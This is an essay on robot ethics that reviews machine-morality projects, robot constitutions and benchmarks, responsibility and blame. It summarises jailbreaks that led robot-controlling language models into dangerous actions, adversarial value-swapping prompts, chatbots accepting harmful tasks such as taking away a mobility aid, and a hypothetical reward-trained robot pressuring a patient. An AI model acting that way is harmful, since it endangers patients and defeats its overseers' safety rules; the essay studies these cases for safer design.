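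Soon after the team put Delphi online, users found that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and that it approved of genocide if that made everybody happy. The team added warnings and corrected many answers. Zeerak Talat and other critics objected to the project itself, partly because an average of crowd workers' opinions shows what those people approve of, which isn't necessarily what is right.

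Later projects from overlapping teams no longer gave instant verdicts. ClarifyDelphi (2023) first generates a question, such as why someone did something, selected because its answer could change the verdict. That would help with a refused dose, where the patient's reason matters a great deal. Value Kaleidoscope (2023) lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, including conflicting ones. For the refused dose, it might list both autonomy and health, but a robot would still have to choose between them. Meanwhile, general-purpose language models became good enough to answer moral questions without a special moral dataset, so many robotics researchers now start with those models.

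A robot that learned from the public might behave differently from one that learned from ethicists. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about deception in two situations. In one, an older adult was learning to sort pills, and deception might keep him engaged. In the other, a child was playing Connect Four, and an adult or a robot could let the child win. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to five theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships and people's needs.

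When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public was significantly less willing to accept deception about the pills than about the game. The experts were too, under every theory except social justice theory. When each learner had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care (p = 0.03). That result is weak because the researchers ran six tests for each case, and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

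The survey is good evidence that people think deception is worse when more is at stake, but poor evidence that the public and the experts agree, because every test compared the pills with the game and none compared the two groups. The experts were also applying theories they may not believe. The analysis left out the experts' uncertain answers, which were 22% of their answers about the pills and 38% of their answers about the game. By the Andersons' standard, those are the cases where a robot might need human help.

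### Robot constitutions

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, in which a single neural network takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes RT-2 as the turning point, because that model treated a robot's actions like words in a sentence and learned from web data and robot demonstrations together. Such a model absorbs moral attitudes from its training data without anyone listing them. A robot constitution is a way to put readable rules on top. The check takes four steps:

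1. The software puts the constitution at the start of the model's prompt.
2. It adds a camera image, a description of the robot's situation and the instruction it is considering.
3. It asks whether the instruction violates the constitution.
4. The model answers true or false, gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a better instruction.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identified a fire hazard, cited the rule about hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

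Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had already tried a hand-written constitution on a robot, generated rules from data instead. They took ordinary camera images of homes and offices and had a model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. An image generator made the change, and the model wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

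Another program merged the rules and removed overlaps. The researchers could then have a model invent a case where a rule failed and rewrite the rule to cover that case. For example, a robot surgeon that obeyed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because the first cut injures the patient. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead.

To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from altered images, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. They measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. They also ran an adversarial version, in which they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

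| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score is 84.3%, but the constitution that achieved it gained most of its advantage in the adversarial version. In normal use, the model scored only about four percentage points higher with that constitution than with no rules. Even this comparison is slightly unfair, because the model without rules had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question.

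The long constitution did best under attack because specific rules don't depend on a model's sense of good and bad. Even a model with its morals reversed can tell whether a robot has left a fenced area, though not what a good person would do. The drawback is that the rules run to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so few nurses would read them. Amending a constitution didn't always help, and ten rounds of it lowered the normal score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%.

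Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a second model with a constitution could catch commands from a robot that someone had tricked. Alexander Robey and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could make language models controlling robots, including a commercial robot dog, produce dangerous actions. Sermanet's team took seven dangerous driving commands from that work. The model caught all seven with several of the constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. But a model that rejected every command would also have scored 100%, since all seven were dangerous.

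In a live test over a video call, the model classified cutting a banana as acceptable and cutting a hand as unacceptable. On another occasion it classified cutting the banana as unacceptable because a rule protected fragile items. It also classified cutting an egg as unacceptable, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as a mistake because people disagree about it.

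A similar problem would arise if a patient refused her heart medicine. One generated constitution has a rule to "obtain consent before performing any actions" and another to "always prioritize" people's safety and well-being. Taken strictly, "always" would have the robot keep pressing her to take the medicine, as Asimov's First Law would. If the model applies "always" less strictly, how much weight it gives her consent depends on its training. A hospital could amend the rules, as Sermanet and colleagues want people to do. They don't propose a universal constitution, because a factory may want its robots to freeze when people approach, while a hospital needs them to work near people.

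### Newer tests, and the gap between seeing and knowing

Some of the same researchers developed a second version of the benchmark that focuses on physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images with a physical limit that the robot had to respect. One scenario came from a hospital report about a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model had to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether pointing at the child and telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

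GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the type of injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios. They were worse at judging actions, with best scores of 74% for an action's effect on the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. When the danger appeared in a video, accuracy at recognising it fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. The video scores are more relevant to a care robot, which gets its information from cameras.

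In the image tests, models had to respect limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", but they pointed to an object that broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This is more a failure of engineering knowledge than of values, but a robot that misjudges its own strength can still drop a patient. Training models to reason about the limits before answering improved their results. Developers have released stronger models since September 2025, so the scores are out of date, but a hospital should still check for the same gap between text and video.

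This benchmark used generated images and videos, and no robot moved. *HazardArena* (2026) is a newer benchmark for vision-language-action models, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) covers both understanding a risk and responding to it. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) argues that evaluation has to move into physical space. Researchers can reset a simulated kitchen after an accident, so a simulation doesn't show whether a robot could recover from one in a real kitchen. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* concludes that safety benchmarks haven't kept pace with what the models can do.

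### Harmful instructions in harmless words

Average scores can hide a single disastrous answer. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) therefore looks for individual failures. It treats a language model like an aircraft part. If the model fails dangerously in even one early test, nobody should use it until engineers have found and fixed the cause.

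To test for discrimination, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B unfinished sentences about robot tasks, changing only the description of the person, and measured how likely each ending was. GPT-3.5 rated a "gypsy" person's office as likely to be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although both words refer to the same group. It rated blind people low on trust as co-workers, and almost always ranked asking a non-disabled person to cook dinner above asking a disabled person, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B selected disgust as the robot's facial expression for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people.

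These results suggest a risk for robots that adapt to culture. If engineers tell a robot that a patient is Iraqi so that it greets her properly, that word could also lead the model to treat her worse. Engineers could leave out personal details that a task doesn't need, but the robot may still pick them up from its camera or a conversation.

In the safety tests, Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate household tasks and 31 harmful ones as acceptable or unacceptable. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one harmful task, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking away someone's mobility aid, which could leave a wheelchair user stranded. All four rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

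That last result matters most for robots, because people rarely say that what they are asking for is a crime. A robot is more likely to be told "put the wheelchair in the corner" than "strand the patient", and it has to work out that the first instruction can have the same effect as the second.

The study ran each version of the prompt only once per model, involved no robot, and used models that are now old. Some of the scoring is also too harsh. In one part, the researchers asked only how difficult a task would be, and counted it as a safety failure when a model rated theft as feasible. Theft often is feasible, and a model that rates it that way may still refuse to steal. So the failure counts are not estimates of how today's robots behave, but the shower-room example would be useful in any test of them.

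Every constitution in the ASIMOV results would fail the aircraft standard. A score of 87.7% means the model disagreed with people about roughly one instruction in eight. Some disagreements may be as minor as the one about the banana, but others may be dangerous, so engineers need a way to decide which mistakes they can tolerate.

### Acceptable misalignment

An October 2026 paper makes this the central question. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that nobody can foresee everything they will do. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible in theory as well as in practice, for four reasons:

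- **Authority:** not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so the people who choose may leave some views out.
- **Selection:** a short list of values leaves much to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- **Change:** people's values change over time.
- **Technical realisation:** engineers may be unable to encode or teach values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

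Van Lier and colleagues conclude that engineers should ask when misalignment is acceptable, as well as trying to maximise alignment. They compare a robot to a playground, where designers can't prevent every fall but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

On their account, misalignment is acceptable if the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions is limited and is justified to the people who bear it. Whether the risk is limited depends on the probability of harm, how many people could be hurt, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. The assessment must also be open to revision, because new dangers appear. For example, playground equipment that was once safe now sometimes burns children in hotter summers.

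The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't fully specify how. Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first test the machine and make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that can't see. Experts then list what could go wrong in a particular setting. Next, an organisation such as a hospital or museum tries the robot out gradually and eliminates unwanted behaviour. The robot can enter private homes only after these stages, and it may learn new things there within the limits set by the earlier trials.

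A ward could apply this to refused medicine. It could limit the harm by using a robot that physically cannot hide a tablet or force a patient to take one, and that reports every missed dose of a dangerous drug. It could also explain the remaining risk to patients, let them choose a nurse instead, and review the robot's records each month. The ward could then tolerate a needless call to a nurse, but not an unreported missed dose of insulin.

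### Impossible, or only difficult?

Whether the four challenges prove full alignment impossible depends on whose values the robot must match. Suppose Ruth wants the robot in the lounge to be silent and Omar wants it to read the news aloud. It can't do both at once, so no engineer could align it fully with both. This impossibility supports the challenge of authority, but it arises only when people make incompatible demands on the same robot. When the robot brings Ruth her own painkiller, it may need to match only her values.

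The challenge of selection is weaker, because conflicting values on a list don't make misalignment inevitable. People can agree on which value takes priority in a given situation and write this down as a defeasible rule. Such agreements are hard to reach, and some conflicts may have no answer that everyone accepts, but van Lier and colleagues don't show that every list must fail.

A robot that never updated would fail as people's values changed. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which makes keeping up with change part of the task. A hospital may take months to notice that its patients' attitudes have shifted, so its robots will sometimes be out of date, but a patient who changes her mind about reminders can tell the robot immediately.

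Van Lier and colleagues ask whether engineers can encode human values adequately, but raising the question doesn't show that they can't. The heartburn tablet suggests a better argument. Any finite set of cases fits more than one rule, so no amount of testing can guarantee that a robot will judge the next case correctly. But the robot might still judge every case correctly, even if no one can prove in advance that it will, just as hospitals can't prove this about their nurses.

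The challenges therefore rule out alignment only where people's demands conflict. Elsewhere they show that alignment is difficult and that a robot with varied work will probably make mistakes. This is enough to justify planning for mistakes, so the practical proposal holds even though the argument for it is overstated. Van Lier and colleagues also point out that, whether or not alignment is possible, a robot can match people's values almost perfectly and still do something unacceptable. For example, it could handle 9,999 refusals well and then give one patient a fatal dose, and its excellent average would not make her death acceptable.

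The proposal brings back the challenge of authority, because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues assign much of the decision to groups of experts and other stakeholders, who may disagree about risks as much as they do about values. The order of the stages is also questionable. If hospitals try out robots before private homes do, sick people will face some of the earliest mistakes, even though van Lier and colleagues warn against placing the whole burden on vulnerable users. A museum would be a fairer place to start, but a robot would learn little there about what to do when someone refuses medicine.

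## Does a robot that follows moral values act morally?

Suppose a care robot responds well whenever a patient refuses a dose. The robot acts in accordance with the patient's autonomy, but this doesn't show that it acts because of the patient's autonomy.

Immanuel Kant illustrated the difference in 1785 with a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child. Kant thought that if the shopkeeper does this only to protect his business, his conduct is honest but has no moral worth. Similarly, a robot might leave a patient in peace because its battery has died or because a programmer limited it to two reminders, while a nurse might do so because she thinks the decision belongs to the patient. The result for the patient is the same, but in religious traditions that require a right intention, only the nurse would deserve credit.

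Motives also matter to people who care only about conduct, because they can affect what an agent does when circumstances change. Kant's shopkeeper may overcharge a tourist who will never come back, and the robot may leave after two reminders even if the patient slept through both. Someone who asks whether a robot acts because of a value may therefore want to know whether its conduct changes when the moral reasons change, or whether it cares about those reasons and deserves credit for acting on them. These questions can have different answers, since a robot might respond to moral reasons without caring about them.

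### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, who was a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and later gave a shorter account in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

| Kind | What makes it ethical | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended this | Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of child riders |
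| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safety or security | A cash machine that gives out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information and resolves conflicts between principles | Asimov's fictional robots |
| Full ethical agent | It makes moral judgments and also has consciousness, free will and thoughts about the world | A normal adult human |

One machine can be several kinds of ethical agent. A care robot whose drawer can't release the wrong pill is an implicit ethical agent. The Andersons' medicine robot comes close to being an explicit ethical agent for its single task.

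Moor thought robot ethics should aim for explicit agents. Implicit agents can't do enough, because more autonomous robots will meet situations that no built-in reflex covers, and full agents may never exist. Explicit agents might also do some jobs better than people. After Hurricane Katrina, the human relief effort in New Orleans was badly coordinated, and Moor imagined a robot that could keep track of supplies and decide fairly whom to help first. But he didn't think competence alone gives a robot the right to decide. Even if a robot were an excellent judge of what someone should eat next, she could still reasonably want to choose for herself.

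Moor answered several objections. A chess computer plays well without consciousness or free will, so a robot might make good moral decisions without them. People need free will to resist temptation, but engineers could build a robot that is never tempted. A robot without empathy could infer what people need from their behaviour. Moor considered robots' lack of common sense the most serious objection, and expected explicit agents to work only in limited settings. Language models have weakened this objection, though they still make mistakes about physical danger that few adults would make.

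The comparison with chess is convincing about a robot's conduct but not about its motives. A chess move can win whatever the motive behind it, but an act done for show may not be kind. Moor claimed that explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it, yet he also wrote that they might only "act as if" they had general principles. He recommended understanding them through the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Moor's example is a word processor that "believes" a word should have a different spelling. A robot can act on moral beliefs in this weak sense, but that doesn't imply that it cares about them.

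### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent doesn't need a mind. In their view, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside cause, and can adapt its rules to experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They called this "mind-less morality" and compared such agents to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, but nobody holds it responsible for its conduct as they would a person. If an artificial agent causes harm, people can modify or remove it.

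This definition helps people identify which machine to fix. But it would also cover a heating system that learns a patient's habits and keeps her from freezing, which is far from what "moral" usually means.

Kenneth Himma set a much higher standard in 2009. He argued that a moral agent must choose its actions freely and know right from wrong, and that both abilities require consciousness. Praise and punishment also make little sense for something that can't feel them. He allowed that a conscious machine might qualify. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so a hospital couldn't use his standard to choose a robot.

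Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in 2021 that machines can't be moral because moral decisions are personal. Someone who makes a hard choice has to live with it and may feel remorse, and her character affects how seriously others should take her opinion. When an experienced nurse tells a family that more treatment would be cruel, they have reason to listen partly because of who she is. Amanda Sharkey, who studies robot ethics in Sheffield, England, thinks robots lack the biological foundation of human morality, which depends on living bodies and on the attachments that evolved as animals cared for their young. She would rather people build safe robots than call any robot ethical.

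Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Floridi and Sanders could accept that a robot feels no remorse, and Sharkey could accept that it can cause good or evil. But if moral judgment depends on attachments, as Sharkey argues, a robot without them will probably misjudge some social situations, and researchers can test whether it does.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks people shouldn't build artificial moral agents even if they can. In an essay called "Robots Should Be Slaves", she argued that robots are tools that people own, so their makers and owners must answer for what they do. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller similarly want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans". This position doesn't require a theory of consciousness, and it allows a robot to follow moral values. A lift that won't move when overloaded is still a tool, even though it protects its passengers.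 In the same way, a robot could accept a patient's refusal without anyone treating it as a colleague who shares the blame.

### The responsibility gap

People are harder to hold responsible for a robot's actions when the robot learns. Suppose a hospital's robot earns a reward every time a patient takes her tablet, and it learns that patients agree more often if it waits in the doorway. A patient who has refused her tablet tries to squeeze past the robot, falls and breaks her hip. The programmer didn't write this behaviour, the nurse didn't order it, and neither predicted it. The robot blocked the door, but it can't feel guilty or suffer punishment.

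The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can control it and knows roughly what it will do. Matthias argued that machines that learn take away some of this control and knowledge, so it can be unfair to blame anyone. In 2007, Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be wrong if nobody could fairly take responsibility for the deaths they caused.

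One reply is that makers don't have to foresee the exact accident to be at fault. Anyone who rewards a robot only for getting patients to take their doses should expect it to find ways to pressure them. The makers could have added a penalty for blocking someone's path, or stopped the robot from learning after it left the factory. If they did neither, they were careless in an ordinary way.

Owners can also accept responsibility for things they can't predict. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before, and a hospital that benefits from a robot could accept the same terms. Institutions can prevent the gap by assigning responsibility in advance. For example, a hospital could appoint someone to check each week how the robot's behaviour has changed and give them the power to switch it off. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed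 a similar standard called meaningful human control. It requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that at least one person involved understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

These replies are more convincing about compensation than about blame. Suppose the makers tested the robot thoroughly, the hospital checked it every week, and the patient still fell. The hospital can pay her, as it might after a rare side effect of a drug, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016, because people may want to punish someone when nobody is suitable to punish. This gap is much narrower than the one Matthias described, and ordinary accidents create it too. A greater danger is that a company will keep poor records and then claim that nobody could have known. Makers' legal duties to keep records and manage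 risks should make this excuse harder to use.

### How people blame robots and humans

Many people are willing to blame a robot, whatever philosophers conclude. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first published comparison of moral judgments about robots and humans, and reported two online experiments with 316 people. Later studies used much the same story, in which a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees a runaway train about to kill four miners. The repairman or robot can do nothing or divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants learn the decision and use a slider to rate the repairman's or robot's blame, from none to the most possible.

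In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings of the repairman and of different robots. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) compared Japanese students with American online workers, using a version in which someone had to open a chute to stop the train. The table gives average blame from the first experiment with drawings and from the comparison of the two countries.

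| Study | Who decided | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz | Mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Human | 41.2 | 14.3 |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Robot | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In both studies, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human far more for sacrificing someone than for doing nothing, but this difference was smaller or reversed for the robot. The robot's appearance also seemed to matter. When Malle and Scheutz drew it with a human-like body but kept the story the same, people judged it much as they judged the repairman.

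The effect is fairly fragile. Malle and Scheutz found it among 633 people, but not when the wording emphasised the victim, and a second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce it. A third, with 423 people, gave a similar pattern for the drawings, though the difference between the mechanical robot and the human wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08). In the comparison between countries, the extra blame for a robot that did nothing wasn't significant among the Americans alone. The extra blame was clearer among people who had said beforehand that the sacrifice was permissible. In both countries, they blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human for refusing to make the sacrifice.

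In the comparison of countries, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans who read about a robot refused to judge it morally, for example because it was only following its program. Some of them blamed the programmers instead.

People may also accept different justifications from humans and machines. Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked participants about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants applied the same norms to humans and machines but blamed them differently. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that they blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Perhaps they thought a pilot had a duty to obey orders but didn't think a machine had the same duty.

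Research on medicine is more relevant to a care robot. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not the same decision by a machine. They allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. So a robot that fetches a nurse when a patient refuses would probably seem more acceptable than one that insists.

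These experiments measure how people assign blame, which doesn't settle who deserves it. In parts of medieval Europe, for example, most people thought it reasonable to put animals on trial. But the results suggest a risk that would concern anyone who shares Bryson's view. If a human face leads people to judge a robot as they would a person, they may forget to ask what its manufacturer did.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

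The best-known argument against building moral robots is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason about moral matters beyond safety and security without real-time human input. They examine the reasons people give for building one and find all of them weak, but they don't argue that such a robot is impossible.

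A common argument for building moral machines is that they are inevitable because robots will work in hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. An AI called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but it passes its findings to a human operator, who decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

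Machine ethicists also say that moral reasoning will stop robots from hurting people. But engineers can usually prevent harm without it, as they do with guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors. If a robot is so complex that nobody can predict its actions, people can restrict where it works. AlphaGo's moves surprised its designers, but it could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suspect that the word "moral" mostly makes robots more attractive to buyers, who may come to believe that the machine cares about them. They also see a contradiction between the claim that robots need morals because they are unpredictable and the claim that morals will make the public trust them.

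Some people also hope that moral robots will refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object with the example of a woman who tries to escape a violent partner after a few drinks, but whose car detects the alcohol and won't start. Some machine ethicists even expect robots to reason better than people, because robots don't get tired or take sides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody can confirm this without already knowing the moral truth, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. They also don't expect the work to teach much about human morality, since people rarely reason by applying ethical theories. They conclude that companies shouldn't sell robots that supposedly reason about ethics until there are better arguments for them.

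Several machine ethicists, including Winfield and the Andersons, replied jointly (Fossa, Neely and colleagues, 2019). They considered the criticised reasons one at a time and disagreed with each other about many of them, so some of the criticism addressed arguments that not everyone in the field had made. But they all thought that studying artificial moral agents was valuable. Other philosophers have objected to the ban on sales and argued that developers should continue if they do so responsibly.

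The critique is right about inevitability and about many uses of the word "moral", but less convincing about a care robot. A guard or a sensor can't determine how many reminders amount to nagging, and keeping the robot on one ward doesn't remove the question. A hospital could follow Corti's example and have the robot call a nurse after every refusal. That would be safe, but the nurse would waste time on vitamin tablets, and some patients would resent the report. Somebody has to weigh these drawbacks, in advance or when the patient refuses. The story about the car also supports the other side. The woman is in danger because her car applies a simple safety rule and can't take her situation into account, so a car with better moral judgment would help her.

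### Do language models understand the reasons they give?

Moor suggested testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. This seemed a demanding test in 2007, but almost any language model can now produce an explanation of why a patient's refusal deserves respect. Researchers therefore disagree about how well the test measures ethical competence.

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues argue in a 2026 Nature paper that current tests measure moral performance but don't establish moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines performance as producing acceptable answers, and competence as producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it, which Haas and her colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to UAB, the American university where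 one of them works, they think proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale, for example when it helps allocate organ transplants.

Some evidence suggests that models' moral explanations don't always match their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared 13 models' moral explanations with human ones. Nearly all the models' explanations belonged to the two highest of Kohlberg's six stages, which is unusual for people, but some models made choices that fitted a much lower stage than the explanations they gave. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on what happens inside the models. Researchers can detect moral categories in a model's internal activity, so its moral language is more than a surface pattern. But models apply their principles inconsistently to particular cases, and sometimes change their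 justifications depending on who is asking.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that pessimists about LLMs' moral reasoning have overstated their case. They reconsidered MoReBench, a benchmark in which experts listed the points that a good answer to each moral dilemma should cover. When three leading models answered 100 of the dilemmas freely, they scored only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to write the lists themselves, as the experts had done. The models' lists included 84% to 89% of the experts' points, and also many relevant points that the experts had left out.

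This is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter. It is weaker evidence of good judgment, because a long list can include the right points without showing which should decide the case. Four small models, one with about 3 billion parameters, scored 81% to 86% on the same task, so the task may not separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar treat writing a list and giving a well-organised answer as different abilities, and leave open whether good performance amounts to genuine competence.

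Most moral tests are also easier than the task a robot would face on a ward. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that test scenarios usually highlight the morally relevant facts and seldom check whether a model notices that it needs more information. In their experiments, models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did worse when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. A robot in a patient's room has to recognise that the phone call from her daughter is relevant among details that are not, such as the weather, the lunch menu and the television.

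Engineers can partly test whether a robot's stated reason affects what it does. Suppose a robot says it is leaving because the patient is competent and has refused. Engineers could run the same case with a patient who is too confused to understand the question, then with one who is competent but has a different name. If the robot still leaves the confused patient without calling anyone, or stays when only the name has changed, its explanation was wrong. If, across many cases, its conduct changes only when the relevant fact changes, it is responding to the reason it gave. That result would be much better evidence than an eloquent explanation, though it wouldn't show that anything matters to the robot.

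### Reliable conduct or moral agency?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates moral competence, the ability to recognise what matters morally and judge it well, from moral agency, the ability to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. A robot needs some moral competence to follow a value, but it doesn't need moral agency. For example, when a patient says no, the robot must understand her, stop asking and call a nurse if she is in danger, but it doesn't have to feel respect for her.

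Reliable conduct is still a demanding standard. To be reliable in untested cases, such as a patient who sleeps through both reminders, a robot has to respond to the reasons behind its rules, at least within its job. This supports Moor's case for explicit agents. A robot would need much more to choose its own morality, which Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney treat as a separate sense of robot ethics.

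Some moral acts need a moral agent. If a robot frightens a patient, it can play a recorded apology, but an apology normally means that someone regrets what happened and accepts responsibility for it. A nurse or a manager should therefore apologise in person. The same is true of promises. A robot can say that nobody will hide medicine in a patient's food, but the patient has good reason to rely on this only if the people who run the ward have promised it too.

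## Is "moral values guiding robot activity" an adequate definition of robot ethics?

A good definition of a field includes everything that belongs to it, excludes everything else, and is clear enough for people to tell the difference. Defining robot ethics as the moral values that guide robot activity seems to leave out part of the field. For example, the duty to apologise to a patient whom a robot has frightened belongs to the ethics of using robots, but it isn't a value that guides the robot.

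The narrow definition also confuses a field with its subject. Criminology is the study of crime, not a set of crimes. Similarly, medical ethics isn't a set of values, since it includes arguments between doctors who accept assisted dying and doctors who oppose it. A supporter of the definition could easily fix this by calling robot ethics the study of the values that guide robots, but it is harder to show that this study covers the whole field.

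### What people mean by "robot ethics"

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), the philosopher Peter Asaro distinguishes three things people might mean by ethics in robotics: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots.

In 2012 Veruggio and Keith Abney gave a different list of three meanings of "robot ethics". The first is an applied ethics that deals with how robots affect society, including the risk that they worsen existing inequalities. The second is the moral code that programmers put into a robot. Veruggio and Abney think every autonomous robot has such a code in a thin sense, because its programmers decided what it ought to do. People can therefore judge that a robot acted wrongly when a bug makes it break the code, even though the robot is unaware of the code. The third is a morality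 that a robot understands and freely chooses.

The two lists overlap but don't match. Asaro sees moral agency as a matter of degree. Children, for example, can't sign contracts and aren't fully responsible for what they do. He puts a robot with a built-in code on the same scale as one that develops its own morality, whereas Veruggio and Abney separate them. Veruggio and Abney also have no separate category for how people treat robots, though their applied ethics could include it where it affects society.

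| Subject | Veruggio and Abney | Asaro | Does the narrow definition include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers, owners and users ought to do | Applied ethics of robotics | Ethics of designers and users | No |
| A code that people put into a robot | Programmed moral code | Ethics built into robots | Yes |
| A morality that a robot chooses for itself | The robot's own moral reasoning | The far end of the scale of moral agency | Yes, if such robots ever exist |
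| How people ought to treat robots | Partly within applied ethics | Treatment of robots | No |

### What the definition leaves out

Suppose an army could build a robot soldier that always obeyed the laws of war. Even if nobody could fault the values guiding it, people could still argue against building it. For example, a government might go to war more readily if none of its own soldiers could die. Asaro asks whether engineers, or a whole society, may ethically develop such systems at all. He adds that armies most want to replace soldiers in cities, where the danger is greatest and enemies mix with civilians. The robot's values can't settle whether to build it, because people have to decide that before the robot exists.

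A hospital might also dismiss five care assistants to pay for a care robot that treats every patient perfectly. The robot couldn't correct this by being kinder to patients. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected large numbers of robots to let most people live in leisure. Asaro calls this naive and thinks it more likely that the wealthy will keep their leisure while poor people compete with robots for jobs at falling wages. Abbo and colleagues describe an analysis of expert discussions about social robots in which employment was one of five main areas of concern.

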